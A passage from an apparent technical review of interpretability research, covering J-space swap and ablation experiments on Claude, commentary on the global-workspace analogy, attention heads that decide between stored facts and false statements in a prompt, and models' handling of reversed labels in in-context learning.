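The continuation result has a different limitation, because the swap covered only the question's tokens. The passage's tokens kept their original amounts of "Spanish", and the model could attend to them as it wrote. We can conclude only that the continuation does not depend on the label at the question's tokens. It might still depend on labels elsewhere. The reported language, by contrast, followed the swapped label even though the whole passage was still in Spanish.

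### Swapping the length of a line

A model continuing fixed-width text has to track the length of each line to know where to break it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eleven such passages and had it continue the text, state the length of a line in characters, or give the first letter of that number. They then swapped every count from 40 to 49 for the corresponding count from 60 to 69, this time at every position in the prompt.

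In one passage, Claude correctly answered "46" when asked for the count, and number words or digits were among the top three J-lens words at 20 positions. The swap changed the answer to "65". When asked for the first letter of the count, Claude answered "F", and the swap changed this to "S", the first letter of any number in the sixties. Numbers appeared at even more positions in this task, although the answer contained no number, so they were not just a sign that the model was about to write one.

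When Claude only had to continue the text, no numbers appeared in the readout, and the swap did not move the line break. The other passages showed the same pattern. Without the swap, Claude did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial.

The unchanged line breaks add little to the missing numbers, however, because of how the swap works. For a single pair of numbers, it changes the activation by

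$$\Delta h = (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

where $c_s$ and $c_t$ are the amounts of the original and the replacement number, and $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their J-lens vectors. If neither number is active, both amounts are close to zero and the swap does almost nothing. The evidence that line breaking bypasses the J-space is therefore mainly that the count does not show up there.

A count could also be missing because the lens doesn't detect the model's format for numbers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the subjects of simple questions, swaps between countries gave the right answer for the new country in 42 of 48 trials, but swaps between number words never worked at normal strength in 48 trials. The researchers suggest that the model either computes with small numbers outside the J-space or represents them along directions that differ from the J-lens vectors. The lens does detect line lengths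 when a question calls for them, but the model might use another format when it is only breaking lines.

### Removing the strongest J-space contents

The language swap changed an active label at only some of the positions, while the line-length swap covered every position but there was little for it to change. Ablation avoids both problems by removing whatever is most active at each token. Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token and removed the activation's component along each of them. They did this over a small, medium or large range of layers, which they call light, medium and heavy ablation. They exempted the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens from an undisturbed run, because removing those might stop the model from stating an answer it had worked out.

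A task's survival under this treatment is evidence that it doesn't need the J-space only if the treatment is strong enough to disrupt tasks that do. Two-hop questions, such as the one about the legs of the web-spinning animal, are the positive control, because they depend on a step that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

Swapping experiments confirm that the J-space carries this hidden step. For 90 two-hop prompts, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for the unspoken concept from other prompts that implied it in different ways. They split the probe's direction into a J-space component, which held only about 10 to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space component for another concept's changed the answer to match the new concept in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's rate fell to 6% when they held the concept's J-space coordinates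 at their original values, so most of its effect had also passed through the J-space.

Heavy ablation reduced Claude's accuracy on the two-hop questions from nearly perfect to almost zero, so it is strong enough to break two-hop reasoning. However, a task Claude can still do under ablation could rely on weaker J-space contents, since about 25 vectors are typically active at once.

At most positions in ordinary documents, ablation changed the next-word prediction far less than it changed the answers to two-hop questions. The predictions that did change often depended on an inference from the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. In those cases, the model still predicted a plausible but more generic word.

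Gurnee and colleagues then tested fourteen tasks, using the intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, for comparison.

| Tasks | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), odd one out, finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD), sentiment, judging grammar (CoLA) | Scores at or near normal, even under heavy ablation |
| Two-hop questions, trivia (TriviaQA), analogies, Caesar ciphers, translation, summaries, sonnets | Scores well below those of intact Haiku 4.5 |
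| School mathematics problems (GSM8K), answered directly or with written reasoning | Much less harm when the model writes out its reasoning |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can still classify text and extract information from it, but loses much of its ability to generate content that depends on what it has inferred about the context. The form of the answer might explain some of the difference. In all the tasks the model can still do, the answer is in the text or comes from a short list of options, and leaving the most likely next tokens intact probably protects such answers. Most of the tasks it fails require words that are not in the prompt. Asking the trivia questions with answer options, and the multiple-choice questions without them, would distinguish between the two explanations.

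It is unclear whether factual recall depends on the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that do not involve the J-space. But trivia scores fell sharply when the J-space was ablated, and replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space changed the answer to a question about France's capital from Paris to Beijing. The swap shows that recall can take its subject from the J-space, while ablation tests whether recall works without the J-space. Recall could use the J-space and still work without it if the model also represents the subject in another form, which may be easier to use when the right answer is among the options.

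### Why written reasoning protects arithmetic

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the mathematics result occurs because written steps hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold internally. Their analysis of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 suggests how this could work. When Claude answers directly, it has to compute 21, then 42, then 49 in a single pass through its layers. Replacing 21 with 63 in the J-space made 133 the most likely answer, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 the most likely answer, which is 63 + 7. The later steps therefore use the earlier results from the J-space.

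Swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, which suggests that the first addition happens outside the J-space. The model still seems to need the J-space to pass on the result. If it writes "21" in its reply, however, the number becomes an ordinary input token, like the 4 and the 17, and the next step can start from there. Ablation can still interfere with individual steps, but it no longer removes the only way to pass results between them.

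### Do instructions reach the rest of the activation?

Ablation and swaps show what a behaviour depends on, but not whether instructions can change representations outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues state in their main text that instructions like the ones they tested cannot change how the model represents the same text there. In their experiment, Claude had to imagine, for example, that JavaScript code was Python. This raised the label "python" but barely moved a probe for the programming language itself.

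The appendix that describes the experiment has a more cautious heading, which states only that such instructions affect the J-space "more than other representations". This fits the numbers better, because the instruction may have shifted the probe by as much as one standard deviation, which is between a sixth and a third of the shift that real examples produced.

A small effect is also likely because the probe is built from real examples. Real Python and JavaScript contain different characters, as do uppercase and lowercase text. An instruction cannot change the characters in the text, so it could never fully reproduce the difference the probe measures. The experiment also tracks only one direction for each of its four properties, so an instruction could change many other directions without affecting what these probes measure.

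When a prompt told a model to think about aquariums, its activations became more similar to Lindsey's concept vector for aquariums. Gurnee and colleagues found that only 6 to 7% of the variance of such vectors typically lies in the J-space, so the instruction might have changed a representation that is mostly outside it. But strengthening only the J-space component would also increase the similarity, because a component with 6.5% of a vector's variance has about a quarter of its length ($\sqrt{0.065} \approx 0.25$). Measuring the components inside and outside the J-space separately under "think" and "don't think" instructions would show whether the instruction affects both.

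### Telling the model to continue in French

Instructions could change the language a model writes in even if they could not change how it represents Spanish text outside the J-space. Continuing a passage in its own language is automatic in Gurnee and colleagues' sense, but a model given a Spanish passage and a short instruction to continue in French will normally do so.

A process that doesn't depend on the J-space can therefore still respond to instructions. Instructions also can't always remove something from the J-space, since concepts that Claude was told not to think about still appeared there.

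Neither of the two swap experiments included an instruction to change languages, so we must infer its probable effects from other results. The model must still interpret the Spanish text to continue it sensibly. If the instruction comes after the passage, the causal mask also prevents it from changing the passage's encoding. The main change must therefore come when the model chooses its words.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of language is partly separate from the choice of meaning. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the J-lens showed the English word "big" in the intermediate layers, along with the word "Chinese". Replacing "big" with "long" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long".

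They also found features in Claude's MLP layers that seem to combine a meaning with a language. One responds to the concept of water in several languages and to common French words such as "avec", and it promotes the beginning of "eau", the French word for water. In a French passage, the preceding words could activate the French part of such a feature. In a Spanish passage with an instruction to switch to French, the preceding words can't do this, so the instruction has to indicate that the next word should be French. After the model has written a sentence in French, its own words could indicate this instead.

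On this account, the instruction changes the information that guides the choice of words but not the mechanism that chooses them. It may also make the choice of language depend temporarily on the J-space. That would explain why ablating the J-space badly impaired translation, where the target language usually comes from an instruction. But translation also requires the model to carry over the meaning of a whole text, and the ablation may have disrupted that instead.

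A more direct test would swap "Spanish" and "French" in the J-space, in one run as the model writes its first French word and in another after it has written several sentences. If the account is right, the early swap should make the model write Spanish and the late one should have little effect. Researchers could also test line breaks by telling the model to use a new line width. The instruction might change the length at which the model breaks lines without changing how it counts characters.

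### The global-workspace reading

Gurnee and colleagues interpret their results through global workspace theory, the psychologist Bernard Baars's account of consciousness. In this theory, many specialised processors in the brain work in parallel and largely in isolation, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. In the paper's analogy, the J-space is the workspace, and processes such as line breaking run outside it. Gurnee and colleagues limit the comparison to how information is used and take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

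The model's weights partly support the analogy. In the middle layers, MLPs amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and 1% of the attention heads are especially good at carrying J-space contents from one token to another. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues added a concept to the activations while Claude read a question about whether it had noticed an inserted thought. Claude reported the concept 54% of the time with these heads intact and 9% of the time with them removed. In ordinary text, removing them changed the most likely next word at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

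The analogy is incomplete on the point that matters most for instructions, because Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that processing outside the J-space consists of clearly encapsulated modules with specific functions. A process that does not use the J-space may still draw on the rest of the activation, which accounts for at least 90% of the activation's variance. The experiments show that the model can break lines without a count in the J-space, but they do not show that line breaking is isolated from other information in the model.

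*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains three responses that Anthropic invited from specialists. One is *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the neural version of workspace theory. They call the discovery of the J-space a landmark and accept that its contents are globally available in the sense their theory requires. They argue that training produces a distinction between encapsulated modules and a workspace in a network that starts with neither, because the distinction is useful for flexible planning. Their claim about modules goes beyond what Gurnee and colleagues say they have shown.

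Dehaene and Naccache also list differences from the brain. The J-space's directions run through the same units as everything else, and a transformer lacks the loops that sustain activity in the brain's workspace. They initially objected that the paper did not show ignition, the sudden all-or-none entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then gave Claude blends of two country names. In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network they usually settled on one country. The rest of the activation settled too, only slightly later and less sharply than the J-space, so the effect isn't specific to the J-space.

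Dehaene and Naccache also suggest testing what the J-space is needed for by using sequences where the first word determines the last, so the model has to remember the first word across a gap filled with unrelated words. They report preliminary results in which ablating the J-space impairs the prediction when the gap is long but not when the two words are adjacent. If this holds up, the same association can be automatic when the words are adjacent but depend on the J-space when they are far apart. A list of automatic tasks would then be too coarse, because the details of a task would matter as much as its type.

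The philosophers and consciousness researchers Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long distinguish three increasingly strong claims. The first is that a model has some representations it can report and use flexibly. The second is that these representations form a unified stream with shared mechanisms. The third is that the stream has the full structure that workspace theory describes, including modules. They think the paper strongly supports the first claim. They see signs of the second in the J-space's limited capacity and in the attention heads that carry its contents, but they are not convinced, because those heads might serve only parts of the J-space.

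They also point to a possible selection effect. The J-lens picks out directions by their influence on future words, so these directions should have large effects inside the model even if they work through unrelated mechanisms. In that case, the processes outside the J-space may have little in common except that they don't depend on those directions.

The J-space may only approximate the real workspace, if there is one. Butlin and colleagues call this hypothetical structure the W-space and suggest that it could include concepts without a single-token name, such as a sheepdog, or a dog as the one performing an action. A process could then look automatic because it uses workspace contents that the lens cannot read. This matters more for line breaking, where most of the evidence is the count's absence from the lens readout, than for the language test, where the label was visible.

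### Tests on open models

The third invited commentator is Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind. His commentary includes an independent replication of some of the findings on a model with public weights. Anthropic has also released code for the main methods and an interactive demonstration on open models. In the web-spinning example, the lens recovers an unstated step from Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model.

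Reproducing the two dissociations is harder than recovering such a step, because the model must also be able to answer the questions and produce the right continuations. With an open model, researchers could close the gaps in the original tests by changing the language label at the passage's tokens as well as the question's, removing both labels in the test for a foreign sentence, and using a separate probe to locate the character count during line breaking. If changing the count along the probe's direction moved the line break while the J-space coordinates stayed fixed, that would be direct evidence that a count outside the J-space controls the line break.

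## Recalling a stored fact when the prompt says otherwise

The J-space experiments left the status of factual recall unclear. Other researchers have studied recall by putting a false statement in the prompt and tracking both the stored answer and the stated one from layer to layer. Most of these experiments include no instruction about which answer to trust, so they show the default behavior that an instruction to ignore or believe the false statement has to act on.

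### From the false statement to the answer

*Competition of Mechanisms* uses prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with 117 million parameters, scored the false answer above the true one on 96% of 10,000 such prompts. Applying the logit lens at every layer and position shows roughly how this happens.

The stored answer first appears at the subject's tokens in the prompt's second sentence, where the first MLP layer raises its logit from 0.9 to 1.93 on average. The answer stated in the prompt, "Google", starts out at its own token. In later layers, attention moves information about both candidates to the final position, and some heads copy "Google" by attending to it and raising its logit there. Both logits rise from below 1 in the early layers to about 15 at the end, but after the fifth layer the logit for "Google"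 is higher by a growing margin.

The size of the lead decides which candidate is more likely, however high the two scores are:

$$\frac{p(\text{Google})}{p(\text{Apple})} = e^{\,z_{\text{Google}} - z_{\text{Apple}}}$$

Here $z$ is a word's logit at the final position. A lead of 2 makes "Google" about 7.4 times as likely as "Apple". To find out where the lead comes from, researchers compute how much each attention head, attention sublayer or MLP adds to the two logits and take the difference:

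$$\Delta = \text{logit}_{\text{component}}(\text{Google}) - \text{logit}_{\text{component}}(\text{Apple})$$

A component with a positive $\Delta$ adds to the copied word's lead. In GPT-2 small, the first five layers contribute almost nothing to this lead, and later attention sublayers contribute more than the MLPs.

The rising score of "Apple" suggests that recall continues after the false statement, though the scores of other companies may rise too.

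Models also favour words from the prompt when nothing calls for them. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) calls this contextual entrainment and finds that it depends partly on meaning. A false distracting statement such as "Japan is in Africa" raises the logit of its last word much more than a true one such as "Japan is in Asia". A false claim therefore has an advantage even without any instruction.

### Memory heads and context heads

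Early work looked for individual attention heads that determine whether a model answers with the stored fact or the one in the prompt. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used prompts like "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They paired every country with every other country's capital, which gave 62,992 prompts. Models gave the stored capital more often when the country was common in the training data, and larger models gave it more often overall.

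Yu and colleagues then computed a logit difference for each head and picked one "memory head", which promotes the stored capital, and one "in-context head", which promotes the stated one. They multiplied a head's value vectors, the information it carries forward, by a constant. Pythia-1.4B normally gave the stated capital 26% of the time and the stored one 43% of the time. Multiplying the memory head's value vectors by −0.7 raised the rate for the stated capital to 86.2% and lowered the rate for the stored one to 4%.

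A negative multiplier makes the head push against the answer it normally supports, rather than just switching it off. The result therefore shows that one head can decide the outcome when experimenters reverse it, but not that it does so in normal use. Increasing the share of stored answers was much harder, and amplifying the memory head raised it only to about 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough, because facts enter the residual stream largely through the MLPs.

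The method also failed outside geography. Using the same heads and multipliers on CounterFact, a dataset that covers many kinds of facts, made both the stored and the stated answers less common and invalid answers more common. This may be because the words that the memory head's weights promote most strongly are largely geographical. The head seems to be specific to places rather than involved in memory or truth in general.

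*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) looked for sets of such heads instead of single ones. It places the conflict in the later layers, where information from memory and the prompt merges. It reports that pruning context heads increased the use of memory by 44.0%, and pruning memory heads increased the use of the prompt by 38.5%.

### Two heads that suppress the copied word

In GPT-2 small, the two heads that most favour the true answer, "Apple", over the copied word, "Google", do so by lowering the logit of "Google" rather than by fetching "Apple" from "iPhone". These heads, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, together account for about 70% of all the head contributions that work against the copied word. Both attend mainly to "Google", and they lower its logit by 1.13 and 1.05 respectively. They add less to the logit of "Apple" than the average head in their layers does.

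When *Competition of Mechanisms* removed both heads, the share of factual answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. This is a sixfold drop, but it affected few prompts because the model rarely gave the factual answer to begin with. Multiplying the two heads' attention to "Google" by 5 raised the share to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, doing the same to three heads raised it from 30% to about 50%.

These heads may suppress only false claims, or they may suppress copying in general, whether or not the copied word is true. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* distinguished between these explanations by replacing the false statement with a true one, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads suppressed only false claims, strengthening them should not lower accuracy here. But GPT-2's rate of correct answers fell below 90% with a multiplier of 5 and below 70% with a multiplier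 of 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% with a multiplier of 10, and most of its failures were filler words such as "the" or "also".

Strengthening the heads reduced answers matching the true statement less than answers matching the false one. This doesn't show that the suppression is selective, because the model can produce the true answer by recall as well as by copying, so a general penalty should reduce those answers less.

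A general penalty on repetition helps a model list several answers without repeating any. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied questions that call for such lists. The MLPs promote all the correct answers at once. Attention in the final layers then lowers the logits of answers already given, and the MLPs reinforce this suppression. A mechanism that prevents repeated answers in a list would also lower the logit of "Google" after "developed by Google", regardless of who made the iPhone.

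### What the reproductions confirmed

Two 2025 studies repeated the GPT-2 and Pythia experiments. Both confirmed that attention matters more than the MLPs in determining whether the model gives the stored fact or copies the prompt, and that a few heads have a disproportionate effect. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* counted 412 factual answers in 10,000 normally and 65 with the two GPT-2 heads switched off at the copied word, almost exactly the original result. Applying multipliers of up to 10 to random heads in the same layers had little effect.

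The original study's dataset was less sound than the mechanism it described. The study had meant to include only facts the model knew, but Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* that GPT-2 small gave the true answer to only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts when the false statement was absent. For the other prompts, the model often had no stored answer for the false statement to override. Even after stricter filtering, factual answers made up only about 5% of the total.

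A more serious flaw is that many subjects contain the answer, as "Nintendo DS Lite" includes its maker's name. This was true of 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, and a model can answer these by copying from the subject. With a multiplier of 10, *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* obtained factual answers on 71% of such prompts but only 23% of the others. About five in six of the strengthened heads' factual answers therefore came from prompts whose subject contained the answer. In these cases, the model may have been choosing between two words in the prompt, with little recall involved.

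Repeating the sentence also favoured copying. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the second sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 small gave the true answer 49.8% of the time, about as often as with repeated sentences and strengthened heads. Combining the question with the strengthened heads nearly eliminated the false answer, but the model then gave neither answer on more than 1,300 of 4,329 prompts, so suppressing the copied word evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will give the true one.

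Neither the heads nor their roles carry over reliably to other models or topics. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that strongly promoted the copied word. Switching it off, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the fact, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Many heads may contribute in this larger model, or the logit lens may not identify the important ones. In Pythia-6.9B, *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* found a head that promotes the copied answer when the answer is a place and the true answer when it is a language. Its average contribution is close to zero, so averaging over all topics would hide its effect.

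### When heads change sides

Even for a single topic, an attention head's role depends on how the prompt presents the falsehood. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, asked a Gemma model for capitals with no false claim in the prompt, after one false sentence, and after a coherent paragraph of invented evidence. They zeroed the output of one component at a time and measured how the probability of the stored capital changed.

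When the prompt contained no false claim, removing almost any component lowered that probability. After the coherent paragraph, removing almost any component raised it, and after the single sentence the effects were mixed. So a component that helps recall in one prompt can hinder it in another, depending on what earlier layers have added to the residual stream.

Li and colleagues also took the four heads whose removal most increased the stated answer's probability after a single false sentence. After the coherent paragraph, removing either of two of these heads instead lowered that probability, by 0.17 and 0.13 respectively. The gains from removing heads individually also did not add up. After the paragraph, removing the head with the most helpful individual effect raised the stored answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12. Removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten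 raised it only to 0.14.

To correct this, Li and colleagues run the model twice. The first run records the outputs of a few heads that helped in all three settings, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs. Because the first run is undisturbed, earlier changes can't distort the recorded outputs. Li and colleagues report that this almost completely reversed the preference for the prompt, even after a coherent paragraph, so the stored capitals were still recoverable. They also told the models to answer only from memory, which helped noticeably after a single false sentence.

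### What tips the balance

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the world-capitals experiment on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. It also added five other kinds of facts, such as which sport an athlete plays and who wrote a book.

| Factor | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Model size | Larger models gave the stored answer more often (rank correlation 0.53) |
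| How common the country's name is | Favoured memory in 17 of 31 models, but not in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B |
| Post-training | Stored answers fell by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and rose by 20.9 in Ministral-3 Instruct |
| Stating the falsehood twice | Stated answers reached 85 to 97% in every Pythia model |
| "Is not London" instead of "is London" | Stated answers fell by 42 points in Pythia-12B and hardly changed in Pythia-160M |
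| Coherent passage supporting the falsehood | Stated answers rose in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points |
| 128 tokens about plant cells before the question | Stated answers rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B and fell by 38.8 points in one Ministral-3 model |

The clearest sign of simple copying is that the smallest Pythia model was about as likely to favour "London" after a statement that Poland's capital was not London as after one that it was. The "not" affected Pythia-12B's choice, which therefore depended more on what the statement meant.

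The wording of the question had the largest effect. After the same false statement, Qwen3-14B favoured the stored capital in 0% of cases when the prompt used the question-and-answer format, and in 95% when it continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The 95% result shows that the stored fact was still available after the false statement, but it doesn't show whether the model also retrieved the fact in the question-and-answer format.

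A model may also fail to give a stored answer because it has none to retrieve. When the prompt contained no false statement, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the books' authors correctly, so their preference for the prompt's author is not an override of recall. Fouilhé and colleagues tested every model on plain text, without the chat format that post-trained models normally receive, so the differences due to post-training may not hold in ordinary conversations.

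Irrelevant text can also reduce recall. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 study of six models in which an unrelated passage made the models disregard the stored answer in over 60% of cases. This is unlikely to be a fixed property of how prompts affect memory, because the plant-cell passage affects the models in the table very differently. But because irrelevant text can have this effect, a test of an instruction such as "ignore the context" needs a control with an irrelevant instruction of the same length.

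### Instructing a model to trust memory or the prompt

Prompts that differ only in the instruction can show where in a model the instruction determines whether the answer comes from the stored fact or the context. Minder and colleagues ran a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on this task, once with "Ignore the context" and once with "Only listen to the context", then copied attention outputs at the final token from one run into the other. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer between "London" and "Paris".

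The evidence suggests that those layers contain only the decision about which source to use, not the answer itself, because the stated answer kept a low probability until after layer 24. A second set of swaps, between prompts with the same instruction but different answers, suggested that layer 24 is important for loading both the stored and the stated answer. Minder and colleagues propose that the model first encodes which source to use and that layer 24 then loads the answer from that source.

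They next searched for a single direction in the residual stream that represents this choice. At layer 16, they trained a direction $u$ so that exchanging the activation's component along $u$ between the two runs would exchange the answers. They then removed the instruction from the prompt and set the component to a fixed value:

$$\tilde{h} = h - (u^{\top}h)\,u + c\,u$$

The value $c$ was 6 to make the model follow the context and −6 to make it follow memory. This replaces the component, whereas ordinary steering adds to it.

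In the fine-tuned model, written instructions produced the right answer for both sources on 95% of pairs, and the fixed values on 83%. Setting one number in one layer thus reproduced most of the instruction's effect. The same direction also worked in the ordinary instruct model, which was not trained on the task. Steering scored 73% there, far better than written instructions. In the base model, steering scored 0% without worked examples, but with ten examples it also outperformed written instructions.

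The instruct model's result matters most because it suggests that the direction was not merely a product of fine-tuning. A model that can choose between sources may still fail to because the instruction does not set the direction strongly enough. Consistent with this, the distance between the two instructions along $u$ correlated at 0.908 with accuracy across versions of the model. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

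A trained direction may still create a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) applied the method to six models that must answer from either an image or prior knowledge. Steering without an instruction raised the average share of correct pairs from 14.7% to 37.7%, while a random direction at the same layers lowered it to 5.9%. The direction clearly matters, but the study claims only that training can find a useful control, not that the original models already used it. The evidence of normal use is stronger for Llama, because the instructions themselves move the activation along the direction.

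*To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) used a vector to switch Gemma2-2B between copying from the prompt and recalling stored facts. After a false but authoritative passage, the model gave almost no true answers, and the vector restored some of them. As with the single heads in Pythia, copying was easier to induce than recall, possibly because the prompt always contains a word to copy, while recall depends on whether the weights store the fact and on several earlier steps.

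### Stopped, altered or outweighed

The experiments leave little doubt that the information needed to recall a fact usually remains available after a false statement. The value −6 is the same for every question, so it can't contain "Paris" or "Warsaw". If setting it makes Llama give the right stored answer each time, that answer must come from the weights or from elsewhere in the activations. Part of it can come from the subject's first mention, which the causal mask prevents the later false claim from affecting.

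This is evidence against the idea that recall usually returns the false answer as if it were the stored one. The claim might still alter the subject's vectors in the question, with the model relying on the first mention when steered, but these experiments found no evidence of such a change.

For bare false statements in GPT-2 small, the best-supported account is that copying outweighs recall. The logits of the copied word and the true answer both rise, and the model produces the true answer more often when the copied word's logit is reduced. However, recall is often much weaker than copying. On prompts whose subject didn't contain the answer, strengthening the heads that suppress the copied word produced the true answer 23% of the time and neither answer 45% of the time. Some of these failures occurred because GPT-2 had never stored the fact, and others may be due to the strength of the intervention.

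When instructions are explicit, the choice between the stored answer and the one in the context tends to happen earlier. If layer 24 in Llama loads only the answer that the instruction selects, then "Only listen to the context" stops the last step of recall. The subject would still gain its stored attributes, but no attention head would bring "Paris" to the final position. The instruction would therefore override retrieval but not the earlier steps.

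The evidence for this is incomplete because Minder and colleagues read probabilities at the intermediate layers. If the logit for "Paris" is 5 below the logit for "London", "Paris" has less than 1% of the probability of "London", even if the model fully recalled it. A low probability could therefore mean either that recall was stopped or that the recalled answer was outweighed.

Swapping the subject under both instructions would distinguish them. Keep the claim that France's capital is London, and replace the middle-layer vectors of "France", at both of its mentions, with those of "Italy". Then measure how far the swap lowers the logit of "Paris" relative to that of "Rome" at the final position:

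$$D = z_{\text{Paris}} - z_{\text{Rome}}, \qquad R = \frac{D_{\text{before}} - D_{\text{after}} \;\;\text{under "Only listen"}}{D_{\text{before}} - D_{\text{after}} \;\;\text{under "Ignore"}}$$

Neither city appears in the prompt, so copying can't raise either score directly. An $R$ near 1 would mean that recall still finishes under "Only listen", but the copied word scores higher than the recalled one. An $R$ near 0 would mean that the instruction stops recall before the final position. The swap is also safer than blocking attention to the subject, since later layers can partly make up for what blocking removes.

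Minder and colleagues made a related swap between questions with different stored answers, but only under "Ignore the context", so the matching run under "Only listen" is still missing. That run should use facts that the model recalls correctly when the prompt contains no false claim, with $R$ reported for each fact separately, because an average of 0.5 could mean that retrieval is half as strong for every fact or that it stops for half of them.

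## Following a rule that contradicts a habit or a word's meaning

When a prompt contains a false statement about Poland's capital, attention heads can copy the wrong answer from it. Following a rule often requires more than copying. If a prompt reverses the labels for film reviews, so that "positive" means a bad review, the model still has to work out which reviews are good. The instruction only has to override the model's habit of calling those reviews positive.

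Similar conflicts arise when a prompt redefines a word or requires an unusual ending to a well-known saying. A model that breaks such a rule may never have represented it, or may have represented it but followed the habit anyway.

### Reversed labels

A prompt might read "Review: A dull, endless film. Label: positive. Review: A delight throughout. Label: negative. Review: I loved every minute. Label:". The labels in the examples are swapped, so the answer that follows the pattern is "negative". A model could produce that answer by judging the last review and swapping the label, or by copying the label of the earlier review that most resembles it.

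Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models prompts of this kind with 16 examples per label. They flipped a growing share of the example labels but scored the models' answers against the correct labels. A model that ignores the flips keeps its normal accuracy, a model that guesses scores 50%, and a model that reverses every answer scores far below 50%.

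With all the labels flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. If a model with normal accuracy $a$ reverses a share $r$ of its answers, regardless of whether they are right, its new accuracy is

$$a(1-r) + (1-a)\,r$$

which gives $r \approx 0.84$ here. So this model reversed about five answers in six. The original GPT-3 models only fell to about chance, and the smallest models hardly changed their answers.

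Training models to follow instructions made them worse at reversing the meanings of labels. When the examples had flipped labels, Google's PaLM models scored as low as 31% against the original labels, but their instruction-tuned versions, called Flan-PaLM, never fell clearly below chance. Flan-PaLM was still better than PaLM at learning from examples to use labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" for bad reviews and "bar" for good ones. Its difficulty was therefore specific to using "positive" and "negative" against their usual meanings.

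More recent small models also struggle. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks, using at most eight examples. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct include these:

| Task | Accuracy, 8 true examples | Accuracy, 8 reversed examples | Answers that match the reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
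| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 93.7% | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| News topics (AG News) | 85.6% | 43.9% | 20.8% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 74.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |

On film reviews, the model followed the reversed labels about half the time. It may have been guessing, or it may have followed some sets of examples and ignored others, since each figure averages over five random sets.

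The tasks with more than two labels are more informative because a model can answer wrongly without following the examples. AG News has four topics, and the examples relabel each topic as a specific wrong one. If Llama's mistakes had been spread evenly over the three wrong topics, 18.7% of its answers would have matched the reversed labels, which is close to the actual 20.8%. For SNLI, the same calculation gives 23.1%, and the actual figure was 23.8%. The reversed examples made Llama less accurate on these tasks without teaching it the new mapping.

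Krishna Kumar concludes that examples cannot override the meaning of labels in models of this size, and reports a "semantic override rate" of zero. This rate does not support the conclusion, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed one. The two labels always differ, so any model would score zero.

Eight examples may also be too few. On film reviews, one reversed example lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, gave their models 32 examples. The prompts also kept the ordinary instruction to classify each review as positive or negative, so the examples conflicted with the instruction as well as with the meaning of the labels.

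Neither study told the models in words that the labels were reversed. Waldis and colleagues told models that "yes" and "no" were reversed, and accuracy fell, though the judgement could still be read from the models as they processed the text. When Lampinen and colleagues declared an opposite day, the direction that normally marks true answers reversed only after two worked examples, which suggests that examples can add to the effect of an instruction. They found a similar reversal in a direction for ethics.

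A fair comparison would test one model on the same reviews with only an instruction to reverse the labels, with only examples that have reversed labels, and with both. It would also need a version with the labels "foo" and "bar", to show how much of the difficulty comes from the words "positive" and "negative".

### Correct labels in the middle layers

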